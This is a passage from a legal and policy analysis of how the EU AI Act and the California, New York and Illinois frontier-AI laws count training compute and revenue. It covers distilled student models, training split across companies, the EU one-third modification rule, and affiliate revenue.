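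A developer would therefore have little reason to train a teacher model just to get around a threshold. Developers build large models for other reasons, then distil them because small models are cheaper to run. This produces a capable model with a low compute count, whether or not the developer intended to avoid the threshold.

### DeepSeek's training cost

Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out the teacher model's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was widely reported to have cost $6 million to train. They write that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling the more powerful R1, and that leaving out R1's training made the project look far cheaper than it was.

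The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" (Liu et al., 2024) describes using an internal R1 model to generate reasoning data for V3. It puts V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025 was built on V3's own base model, so the internal R1 was an earlier version, whose cost DeepSeek has not published.

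There is also little sign that the teacher was a large hidden cost. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at about $294,000. If the internal version used as the teacher cost a similar amount, including it would raise V3's total by about 5%. The increase would be larger if DeepSeek had built the teacher on an older base model, because that model's training would also count. The research and failed experiments that DeepSeek said it excluded probably cost much more than either the teacher or its base model.

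The omission could be much larger if DeepSeek also learned from other companies' models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to US lawmakers in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast.

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold for systemic risk and 3% of the state threshold. Adding 5% would not have brought it within the scope of any of these laws. V3 is therefore a poor example of a model that escaped regulation because nobody counted its teacher's compute, though it does show how far a published cost can differ from the cost of a whole project.

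### One student under each law

Suppose a developer has a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 operations at two operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains a 50-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of the teacher's text and other data, which takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

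Under the three state laws, the student is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its own training uses 4.5% of that amount, or 8.5% if the compute the teacher uses to generate text also counts. The student could be a frontier model only if the teacher's training counted too. A regulator might argue that the student is a "material modification" of the teacher, since the laws add the compute used for such modifications to that of the preceding model. This argument is weak for a student trained from scratch, because the developer has not changed the teacher.

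In the EU, the writing counts if the data stay private, so the total is 8.5 × 10^24. That is below 10^25, and the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. But the margin is thin, and how the developer uses the teacher can change the result:

| How the developer uses the teacher | Student's run | Teacher's contribution | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 10 trillion tokens, kept private | 4.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
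| Writes 10 trillion tokens, which the developer publishes | 4.5 × 10^24 | 0 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Writes 15 trillion tokens, kept private | 4.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Supplies probabilities for all 15 trillion training tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Writes 10 trillion tokens, kept private, and gives the student some of its parameters | 4.5 × 10^24 | 3.04 × 10^26 | about 3.1 × 10^26 |

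The European Commission's guidelines do not mention training on a teacher's probabilities, so that entry relies on their general rule that providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The last row follows from the rule on models that start from existing parameters. If a developer made a student by cutting down the teacher's network and retraining what is left, the student's total would include all of the teacher's compute.

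A developer with a teacher of this size can therefore use it to generate up to 13.75 trillion private tokens before the student crosses 10^25 operations. A teacher twice as large could generate only half as many. The EU rules limit how much a developer can use the teacher, but not how capable the teacher can be. A teacher trained with 3 × 10^27 operations would add as much to the student's total as one trained with 3 × 10^25, if both had the same number of active parameters.

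### The EU's exclusion and the same-model rule

The Commission's original position was stricter. Casper and colleagues credited it with counting teacher models used for distillation in its draft guidelines. The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and under the version it published in July, providers "need not" include the training of a parent model. The guidelines give no reason for this exclusion. One reason may be that compute figures are hard to get from another company, but that doesn't explain why the exclusion also applies to a provider that trained the teacher itself and has the records.

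Paragraph 23 of the guidelines may bring some of these student models back into scope. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and including any later development by the provider or on its behalf. It interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, model merging and quantisation (storing parameters less precisely) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

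On a broad reading, the student model is a later stage of its teacher. It then doesn't have to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself, because the model it belongs to has already passed that threshold. This reading fits the purpose of the paragraph, and it would be strange for the Commission to mention distillation there if a distilled model always counted as a new model.

The narrow reading relies on the student's own training. A footnote defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. A run from scratch on 15 trillion tokens fits that definition, so the student would count as a new, separate model. The annex supports this reading because it excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which makes sense only if the parent can be a different model. If every student of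 a provider's own teacher were the same model as the teacher, the exclusion would matter only for teachers made by others.

The wording about parent models that coincide with their students is awkward on either reading. The Commission probably meant that a provider does not have to count the same training twice. Taken literally, the wording would let a provider train a model on that model's own earlier outputs and then leave its entire pre-training out of the count, which the Commission can hardly have intended.

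The narrow reading probably fits the text better for a student trained from scratch. The broad reading is stronger for a student built from the teacher's own parameters, but there the rule on existing parameters leads to the same result. Relying on the narrow reading carries some risk, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice could also reject either reading.

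Whichever reading prevails, the AI Act's capability test applies to the student model. Results from DeepSeek's student models suggest that a student trained with a small fraction of its teacher's compute will usually fall short of the most advanced models overall, though it may come close to them in a particular skill.

### Whose model is the teacher?

A developer that distils **its own released model** is already a frontier developer under the state laws because of the teacher. It has published a transparency report on the teacher and, if its revenue is above $500 million, applies a safety framework to it. It doesn't have to do either for the student. This gap often matters little, because a student can seldom do anything dangerous that the teacher could not.

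The exception is a student that the developer releases more freely than the teacher. Suppose customers can use the teacher only through the developer's servers, where software blocks dangerous requests, but anyone can download the student. The assessment of the teacher may then be of little use in judging what people can do with a downloaded copy. The student is weaker, but its users can remove its safety training, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. The state laws require no public report on this release.

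More goes unreported when the teacher is the developer's own unreleased model. The company is still a frontier developer, because it trained the teacher, but it has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. If it deploys only the student, which isn't a frontier model, it doesn't have to publish a report on either one.

A large frontier developer would still have duties for the teacher. The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires the developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased parameters and the risks of internal use. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. Having a model write 10 trillion tokens of training data is surely extensive internal use. But the summaries are exempt from disclosure under New York's public records law, and the bill does not require them to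 cover the risks of the student. A developer below $500 million in revenue does not have to write a framework or send summaries, so the state would probably hear about its teacher only after a critical safety incident.

In New York, a developer could avoid even these duties. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a company trains its teacher model in Texas, runs it only there and sells only student models in New York, it has no frontier model in New York and is outside the act, even with $50 billion in revenue. The company would have to keep all its other frontier models out of the state too, and New York staff who worked with the teacher remotely might bring the company back under the act. This approach would suit only a company that doesn't sell its best model to the public.

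In the EU, if the teacher is unreleased, the developer's duties depend on which reading of paragraph 23 applies. The duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the market, and the developer has never supplied this teacher to anyone. On the narrow reading, it has placed only the student on the market, and the student's total training compute of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP is too low for a presumption of systemic risk. On the broad reading, the student is a stage of a model that passed 10^25 FLOP, so selling it triggers the full set of duties. A recital to the AI Act also says the duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. The Commission could argue that the teacher falls outside this exclusion because it is essential to the student.

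When the teacher is **another company's model**, that company has obligations for the teacher if the teacher passed the threshold, but none for a student it did not train. The state laws don't cover the student's developer either, because training the student takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU's same-model rule doesn't apply, because it covers only development by the original provider or on its behalf.

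Distilling from another company's model may also add almost nothing to the compute total. The most detailed report so far comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Toner recounts that it accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, the firms obtained 32 billion tokens, about a three-hundredth of what the teacher writes in our example. Generating them with a teacher of the same size would take about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.13% of the EU threshold.

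US policymakers have treated distillation mainly as theft by foreign competitors. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would publicly list the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, and the White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Such measures may make unauthorised distillation harder, but they would not make the resulting student a frontier model. They also would not affect a company that distils its own teacher model or has the seller's permission.

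### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. In its original form, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

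According to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the sponsors included the second definition so that New York's rules would still cover a company like DeepSeek. On DeepSeek's published figures, the clause would not have done so. The act's duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. V3 cost $5.576 million, so DeepSeek would have needed about 18 such models to qualify, each with a teacher that met the first definition.

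The clause would have worked much better against a developer that distilled its own teacher. At $2 per GPU-hour, and with the hardware assumptions of the earlier 45% example, our student costs about $5.6 million to train and its teacher about $375 million. The developer is a large developer because of the teacher, and the student is itself a frontier model, so the developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place before deploying the student in New York. This would have applied even if the developer had kept the teacher in Texas.

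A developer could still have found ways around the definition of knowledge distillation:

- It covered only "supervised learning", so a developer could have argued that it left out reinforcement learning in which the teacher merely scores the student's attempts.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student of equal size was outside it, and a student that learned only the teacher's programming skills might have been.
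- The teacher had to meet the first definition. If a developer distilled a large model into a medium one and the medium one into a small one, the small one was not a frontier model.
- Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run, so the cost of having the teacher write the data did not count toward the $5 million.

Governor Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite has no distillation clause, and its duties start only in 2027, so no developer will have to comply with the clause. (The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the rewrite about a week later, so on paper the clause may have been in force for that week.)

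The public explanations for the rewrite don't mention distillation. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Her first proposal replaced the whole text with California's, nearly word for word (City & State, 2025, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*). The distillation clause probably disappeared because New York copied California's definition, which never included distillation (DLA Piper, 2025). The legislators won back some of their other provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation clause. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the governor's office had "let China off the hook".

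### The case against a distillation clause

The New York act's duties applied only to large developers, so start-ups that had spent less than $100 million on compute were exempt. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the act, made this point in reply to critics, who usually worry about small firms. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, misreads the act by giving the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to prepare for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people. The start-up's model might have been a frontier model, but a company with $30 million can't have spent $100 million on compute.

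Some of the confusion came from the drafting. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill put the $5 million minimum in the definition of a large developer. The distillation clause then had no minimum, so a student model that cost a few hundred dollars to train counted as a frontier model. A law firm's summary, DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed the $5 million for distillation and the $100 million in total spending side by side as criteria for a large developer, so a reader could easily conclude that either was enough.

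Eden's objection would have more force against the same clause in today's state laws. If a distilled model counted as a frontier model there, the start-up would have the lighter duties that apply regardless of revenue. Those duties are modest, but the start-up might not know it had them. It would have to find out whether the model whose outputs it bought had passed 10^26 operations, which the seller may never have disclosed.

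The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, worried instead about the developer of the larger model. It argued that a covered developer that released its model openly would have to assess and mitigate the risks of every smaller model distilled from it, which would be impossible. The act more narrowly required the developer to test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and to describe the test in its protocol. A developer can do that once, before release, without tracking every distilled model. But it would also have had to judge whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk, and for an openly released model that includes considering what other people might do with it.

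Developers also routinely use distillation to make cheaper and faster versions of their models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can be legitimate, as Broadband Breakfast reports. A developer might release ten students distilled from one large teacher. If the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations counted in full toward each student, all ten would be frontier models, including one small enough to run on a phone. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would be worse, because a developer could bring every share below the threshold by making more students. The public internet also now contains a lot of text written by frontier models, so almost any new model learns a little from them. A clause that counted the teacher's compute would therefore have to separate deliberate distillation from ordinary web data.

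Most of these problems arise when the teacher belongs to someone else. A developer that distils its own frontier model knows how much compute the teacher took, has logs of the data it generated, and is already a frontier developer. A clause limited to developers distilling their own frontier models would cover the students of an unreleased teacher without affecting start-ups that buy outputs from others. It would still need a minimum size or capability for the student, or it would cover the phone model too. It also would not cover the firms that New York's sponsors had in mind, which are accused of distilling other companies' models.

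## Can training be divided among companies so that none is covered?

If one company hands its model to another, the second can continue training where the first stopped, without the loss of ability that distillation usually causes. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and passes it to company B, which adds another 4 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold in the three state laws, but each company has stayed below it.

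The two companies might be affiliates or partners under contract. They might also have no relationship, if A has published the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. In each case, the result under state law depends partly on whether B must count A's training as well as its own.

### Two readings of SB 53

California's definition of a frontier model, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any later training or material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

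On one reading, the compute A used to train its model counts toward B's total. B is the developer, A's model is the preceding foundation model, and A's training is the original run. The clause does not require B to have made the preceding model itself. B's total is therefore 1.2 × 10^26, which makes B a frontier developer. A is not one, because it did not apply the later training.

On the other reading, each company's total includes only the computing power it uses itself. The law's separate definition of a frontier developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A has used 8 × 10^25 operations and B has used 4 × 10^25, so neither qualifies. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was before the legislature, relied on this wording to argue that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have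 no duties. A reader replied by quoting the compute clause and asking why the original training run wouldn't count.

Both may be right, because they rely on different definitions. B's model could be a frontier model without B being a frontier developer. SB 53 places its duties on developers, so in that case nobody would have to publish a report on the model or tell the state about an incident involving it.

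Counting computing power by model can be defended on the ground that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original run. The words about the person would still serve to cover a developer that has started a run and plans to take it past the threshold. But it is a stretch to say that B "has used" computing power that A used before B was involved. Counting by person probably fits the wording slightly better, though counting by model fits the law's purpose better, since the finished model is equally capable however many companies trained it.

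New York's definition has the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly left it out and referred only to "computing power that meets the technical specifications". One can still argue that this means the person's own computing power, but the text is no longer explicit. For the same model, B might therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

If the law counts each person's operations separately, a larger group of companies can train a much larger model without being covered. Five companies that each contribute 9 × 10^25 operations can train a model with 4.5 × 10^26, and none of them is a frontier developer unless the law treats them as one person.

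### What lawyers and officials have said

Most published summaries suggest that a model's training compute is added together even if several companies contributed to it, though few address the question directly. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes modifications "applied to the model" but doesn't specify who applies them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois total in similar terms. These are short paraphrases and may not have been written with successive developers in mind.

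Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified, and to estimate each one's cumulative compute. That advice makes most sense if a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to count the original training. Davis Wright Tremaine's advice on New York's law suggests that a company counts only its own training, because it tells an organisation that uses frontier models to check whether "its current training" exceeds the threshold.

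In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) asks whether a developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) must count the compute used to pre-train the base model. Curl, who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology law, writes that the statute "seems to say yes" but calls these developers' obligations unclear, and urges officials to resolve such ambiguities early.

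California's officials have little power to do that. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature removed this power and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for a yearly report, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, so Curl overstates its role by writing that it can update them. Only a court or new legislation can give a binding answer in California.

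New York's Department of Financial Services has more discretion because it can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. It could specify how successive developers should count, although a court might strike down a rule that departed too far from the statutory definition.

Illinois considered an express rule. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, had two sentences on modified models:

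- The original developer would not be a frontier developer on account of a version made by an unaffiliated person.
- The unaffiliated person would be a frontier developer if it met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

The first sentence would have addressed a concern Out of Control raised about California's bill, that a developer might have to update its transparency report whenever a third party modified its model. The second would have confirmed that someone who modifies a model can be a frontier developer. It would not have settled whose compute counts, because it relied on the same ambiguous definition.

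Neither sentence is in the engrossed bill (the version the Senate sent to the House) or in the enacted law. Legislators may have removed the sentences because they thought them unnecessary or because they disagreed with them, so the removal is weak evidence for either reading.

### Two affiliates

Suppose A and B are subsidiaries of one parent with $50 billion in revenue. SB 53's revenue threshold includes affiliates, but its compute threshold doesn't mention them. A court could infer that the legislature deliberately left affiliates out of the compute threshold.

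If all the compute used to train the model counts, whichever company used it, B is a frontier developer, and the group's revenue makes it a large one. If each company counts only the compute it used itself, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer. The rule that adds affiliates' revenue would then not apply, because it only determines whether an existing frontier developer is a large one. The group would have no duties under SB 53 for this model, and it would have given up nothing, since A could transfer the weights by copying a file and the same engineers could continue the work under a new employer.

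California's attorney general might argue that the parent is the real developer because it planned both stages, and so "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intended to use more than 10^26 operations. But company law normally treats a subsidiary's acts as its own, not its parent's. Courts can make exceptions, but SB 53 has no specific rule against splitting, as other laws do.

In New York and Illinois, this arrangement would probably fail on either reading. Both laws define "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, and two subsidiaries carrying out one parent's training plan are a very clear example. The group then counts as a person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A smaller problem is that neither law specifies which subsidiary has to publish the reports.

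Splitting a training run between affiliates therefore has limited benefit for most large companies. From 1 January 2027, a group that escapes SB 53 in this way will still have similar duties in New York if its model is developed, deployed or operating even partly there. The group would avoid answering to California's regulators, but it would still have to do most of the compliance work.

### Two partners under contract

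If neither company controls the other and they have no common owner, they are not affiliates. Splitting the training between them can then reduce the revenue counted toward the thresholds as well as the compute. Suppose A has $50 billion in revenue and B, a start-up, has $100 million. Even if all the compute used to train the model is counted, whichever company used it, B is the only frontier developer, and its revenue is too low for the heavier duties. A's revenue is not counted, although A did two thirds of the training.

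New York and Illinois again address this through their definitions of a person. The definition in the New York State Senate's text includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, as does the Illinois definition. Neither law defines "acting in concert". The term would probably cover a contract under which company A trains a model up to 8 × 10^25 operations, company B continues the training and both share the income. It probably would not cover an ordinary licence for a finished model, because then every seller and customer would form a group. It is less clear whether it would cover A selling B a half-trained model and lending it a few engineers.

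Under Casper and colleagues' definition, a single developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. They chose this definition to stop such entities from dividing up the training of one model. They would also count what a developer buys or outsources. If California adopted both rules, A and B would be one developer with a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

Their definition depends on a formal agreement, so it would miss an unwritten understanding that A will publish a model and B will continue training it. "Acting in concert" could cover such an understanding too, but the state would have to prove it existed. Casper and colleagues accept that detailed standards would still have to address looser collaborations, such as crowdsourced training.

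Their exemption for free open resources excludes anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before it starts work on the new model. Under their definition of a developer, this exclusion also applies to weights published by a formal partner.

The state laws don't need this rule when one company does all the training, because both stages count toward its total on either reading. Adopting the whole proposal could even weaken those laws. A company could publish a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, wait seven months and then continue training it without counting the earlier operations. The delay would hurt a company that competes at the frontier, but would matter much less to one content to stay behind it.

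### A stranger that builds on published weights

Now suppose B has no connection with A and just downloads its model. A and B are not acting in concert, so the result in all three states depends on which of the two readings applies. Each reading produces some results that legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

If the count includes all of a model's training, whichever company did it, a company can become a frontier developer by doing very little training itself. Suppose a published model with 400 billion active parameters took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. A start-up fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations. This takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a six-hundred-thousandth of the original training, and costs about $300 on the earlier assumptions about hardware and rental prices. The model's total is still above 10^26 operations, so the start-up is a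 frontier developer if fine-tuning the model counts as training a frontier model.

The start-up's duties would be fairly light. It would need a transparency report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and a lightly tuned model may be neither. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A large company outside the AI industry would face a heavier burden. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses the open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, its revenue could make it a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework and report regularly on catastrophic risk.

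The example works only if the base model is already near or above 10^26 operations. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, but its published figures allow an estimate for some models. The largest Qwen3 model released in April 2025 has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Airbnb could fine-tune that model and stay far below the state threshold. The problem will arise as developers publish larger models, and some of them may not publish enough information for an estimate.

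If each company counts only the compute it uses itself, companies can do a great deal of training without being covered. Curl warns that application developers such as Cursor (a coding tool) and Harvey (a legal assistant) could circumvent SB 53 by fine-tuning open-weight models. *Out of Control* predicts that large companies will routinely customise other developers' models, and that California will then try to regulate those companies too.

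Most customisation of this kind is harmless, but the same reading would exempt a company that takes a published model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses another 9.9 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make it better at finding software flaws. The original developer may have assessed the model, but only before it gained these new abilities. If the original model was below the threshold, its developer did not have to publish a report on it either.

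As a compromise, Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exempt Airbnb, but it would not reliably exempt the start-up in the example above, because a small AI company's whole business may be AI development even if it trains very little.

#### SB 1047's separate threshold

The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with light fine-tuning more directly. Its June version set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A company that reached that threshold would have become the developer of a new covered model. Under the version that Newsom vetoed, the fine-tuning also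 had to cost more than $10 million.

At $2 per GPU-hour, with the same hardware assumptions as before, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $37.5 million. The cost test would have mattered only if computing prices fell to roughly $0.50 per GPU-hour.

A copy fine-tuned below the threshold was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to keep derivatives of its model from causing critical harm. The start-up that spent $300 on fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer, while a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations would have had all of them. In both cases, someone was responsible for the risks of the modified model. Developers of open-weight models could fairly object that they have little control over how others use their weights.

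SB 1047 did not solve the problem of A and B, because its fine-tuning test applied only to models the bill already covered, and A's model was not covered. The bill also required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably" avoid liability, but that provision concerned who would pay for a violation rather than who had to comply.

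A state could combine the two approaches by counting a model's whole training history but covering a later developer only if its own contribution exceeds a minimum. With a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, B would be a frontier developer and the start-up would not. Companies could still divide the work into smaller steps, for example of 2.9 × 10^25 operations each, so the rule would also need to treat companies that act together as a single developer.

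### The EU's one-third rule

In Europe, companies gain little by dividing the work before a model's release. If company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the European Commission's guidelines treat A as the provider. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. In either case, the provider must count the compute used to train any existing weights that went into the model.

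The guidelines have no special rule for affiliates. A sister company that follows the provider's training plan is presumably acting on the provider's behalf, so its work would count as the provider's own. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's servers, it can be unclear which of them is modifying the model. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor.

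Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, which independently alters someone else's model. The Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.9 × 10^24. That is less than a third of the original (3 × 10^24), so the company is not a provider on this test. But the total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

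It is then unclear who has the systemic-risk duties. The original provider counts only its own training and training done on its behalf, so its total stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The modifier isn't a provider under the numerical test, so if that test is decisive, nobody has the duties.

The Commission could argue that the one-third figure is not decisive, because it is only indicative and taking a model past 10^25 could itself be a significant change in systemic risk. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market under its own name, which arguably describes the modifier. The modifier would reply that adding 32% more compute is no more significant just because the total passes a round number. The extra compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 4%, according to the scaling formula used earlier.

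The Commission's power to designate a model does not solve this problem. The duties fall on the model's provider, so the Commission would still have to decide that the modifier is a provider. Until then, the modifier could reasonably rely on the published test and neither assess the risks nor notify anyone.

The table shows how the result changes with the facts.

| Original model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier | Total | Is the modifier a provider on the numerical test? | Who has systemic-risk duties? |
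|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | No | Apparently nobody |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 | Yes | The modifier |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24, on the original provider's behalf | 1.19 × 10^25 | No | The original provider |
| 9 × 10^24, but the modifier cannot find out or estimate this | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | Yes | The modifier, though it may not know |
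| 6 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes | The modifier |
| 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^26 | No | The original provider, for its own model |

The first two rows differ by 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $250,000 of computing, but the modifier in the second row has the full set of systemic-risk duties. The fourth row reflects a fallback rule, which lowers the threshold to a third of 10^23 FLOP if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute and that model does not have systemic risk. A company that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original model took.

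The gap is narrow for a single modifier. It exists only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, because a modifier that starts from a smaller model has to add more than a third of the original model's compute to reach 10^25. The total cannot go much above 1.33 × 10^25 unless the modifier also generates its own training data. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that directly update the parameters, so generating data arguably does not count toward the one-third test. It does count toward the 10^25 threshold if the data stay private.

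A chain of independent modifiers could go further. If each adds just under a third to the training compute of the model it receives, four can take a model from 9 × 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not specify whether the fourth company should compare the compute it adds with that of the model it received or that of the original model. Companies that planned such a chain together would have trouble claiming they were independent.

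The gap also closes if the original provider has clearly excluded its model from the EU market. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, however little it has changed the model. The company would have to count the original training as well as its own.

In the last row of the table, a company that starts from a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP can add 9 × 10^25, nine times the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider on the numerical test. The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, and it did not want to discourage companies from modifying small models. It also considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification using more than one third of the original compute will change the model's risks, which implies that it should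 anticipate the effects of smaller modifications.

That is a lot to expect when the smaller modification may itself be one of the world's larger training runs. SB 1047 would have made the same company responsible for its modified model after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. For every starting model the bill covered, that threshold was lower than the EU's, which is one third of the starting model's training compute. The EU rule is stricter when the starting model is small, and it would make B a provider if B added 4 × 10^25 operations to A's 8 × 10^25.

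## Whose revenue counts, and in which year?

The three state laws apply their heavier duties only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The test is nearly identical in each state, so a developer below the threshold in one is generally below it in the others.

### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is income before expenses, so a laboratory that takes in $600 million and spends $5 billion is still above the threshold. None of the three laws defines the term further, so the amount could be disputed when another company handles the sale. If customers pay $700 million for a model through a cloud platform that keeps 30%, the developer's gross revenue is $700 million if the developer is the seller, but $490 million if the platform is. Under accounting standards, the seller is generally the company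 that controls the service before the customer receives it. A court would probably start from the developer's audited accounts.

Money from investors is not revenue. If a cloud company pays a laboratory $600 million to use its model, the laboratory passes the threshold for the following year. If the cloud company buys $600 million of new shares instead, the laboratory can spend just as much on training, but its revenue doesn't change.

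The revenue test counts sales anywhere in the world and of any product, including those unrelated to AI. *Out of Control* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems and retailers. These companies have no duties unless they train a frontier model, but any that did would be a large frontier developer from its first training run, even if it had never sold an AI product.

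The revenue threshold applies to the developer and its affiliates "collectively", but it is unclear whether sales within the group count. Suppose a laboratory earns $300 million, all of it from its parent, and the parent earns $300 million from outside customers. Adding the two gives $600 million, but consolidated accounts, which cancel out internal sales, would show $300 million. The second figure seems more sensible because the group received only $300 million from outside.

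### Affiliates and control

Without the affiliate clause, a rich company could stay under the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The clause prevents this by adding the revenue of the parent and the rest of the group. Placing holding companies between the parent and the laboratory doesn't change the result, because the definition includes indirect control "through one or more intermediaries".

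Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024. DeepMind's British company earns most of its income by selling research services to other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet largely decides how much revenue that company has. This makes no difference under the state laws, because Alphabet's revenue counts.

Whose revenue counts then depends on what "control" means, and none of the three laws defines it. The Counsel Stack text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define "affiliate" but not "control". The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text defines "affiliate" in the same words.

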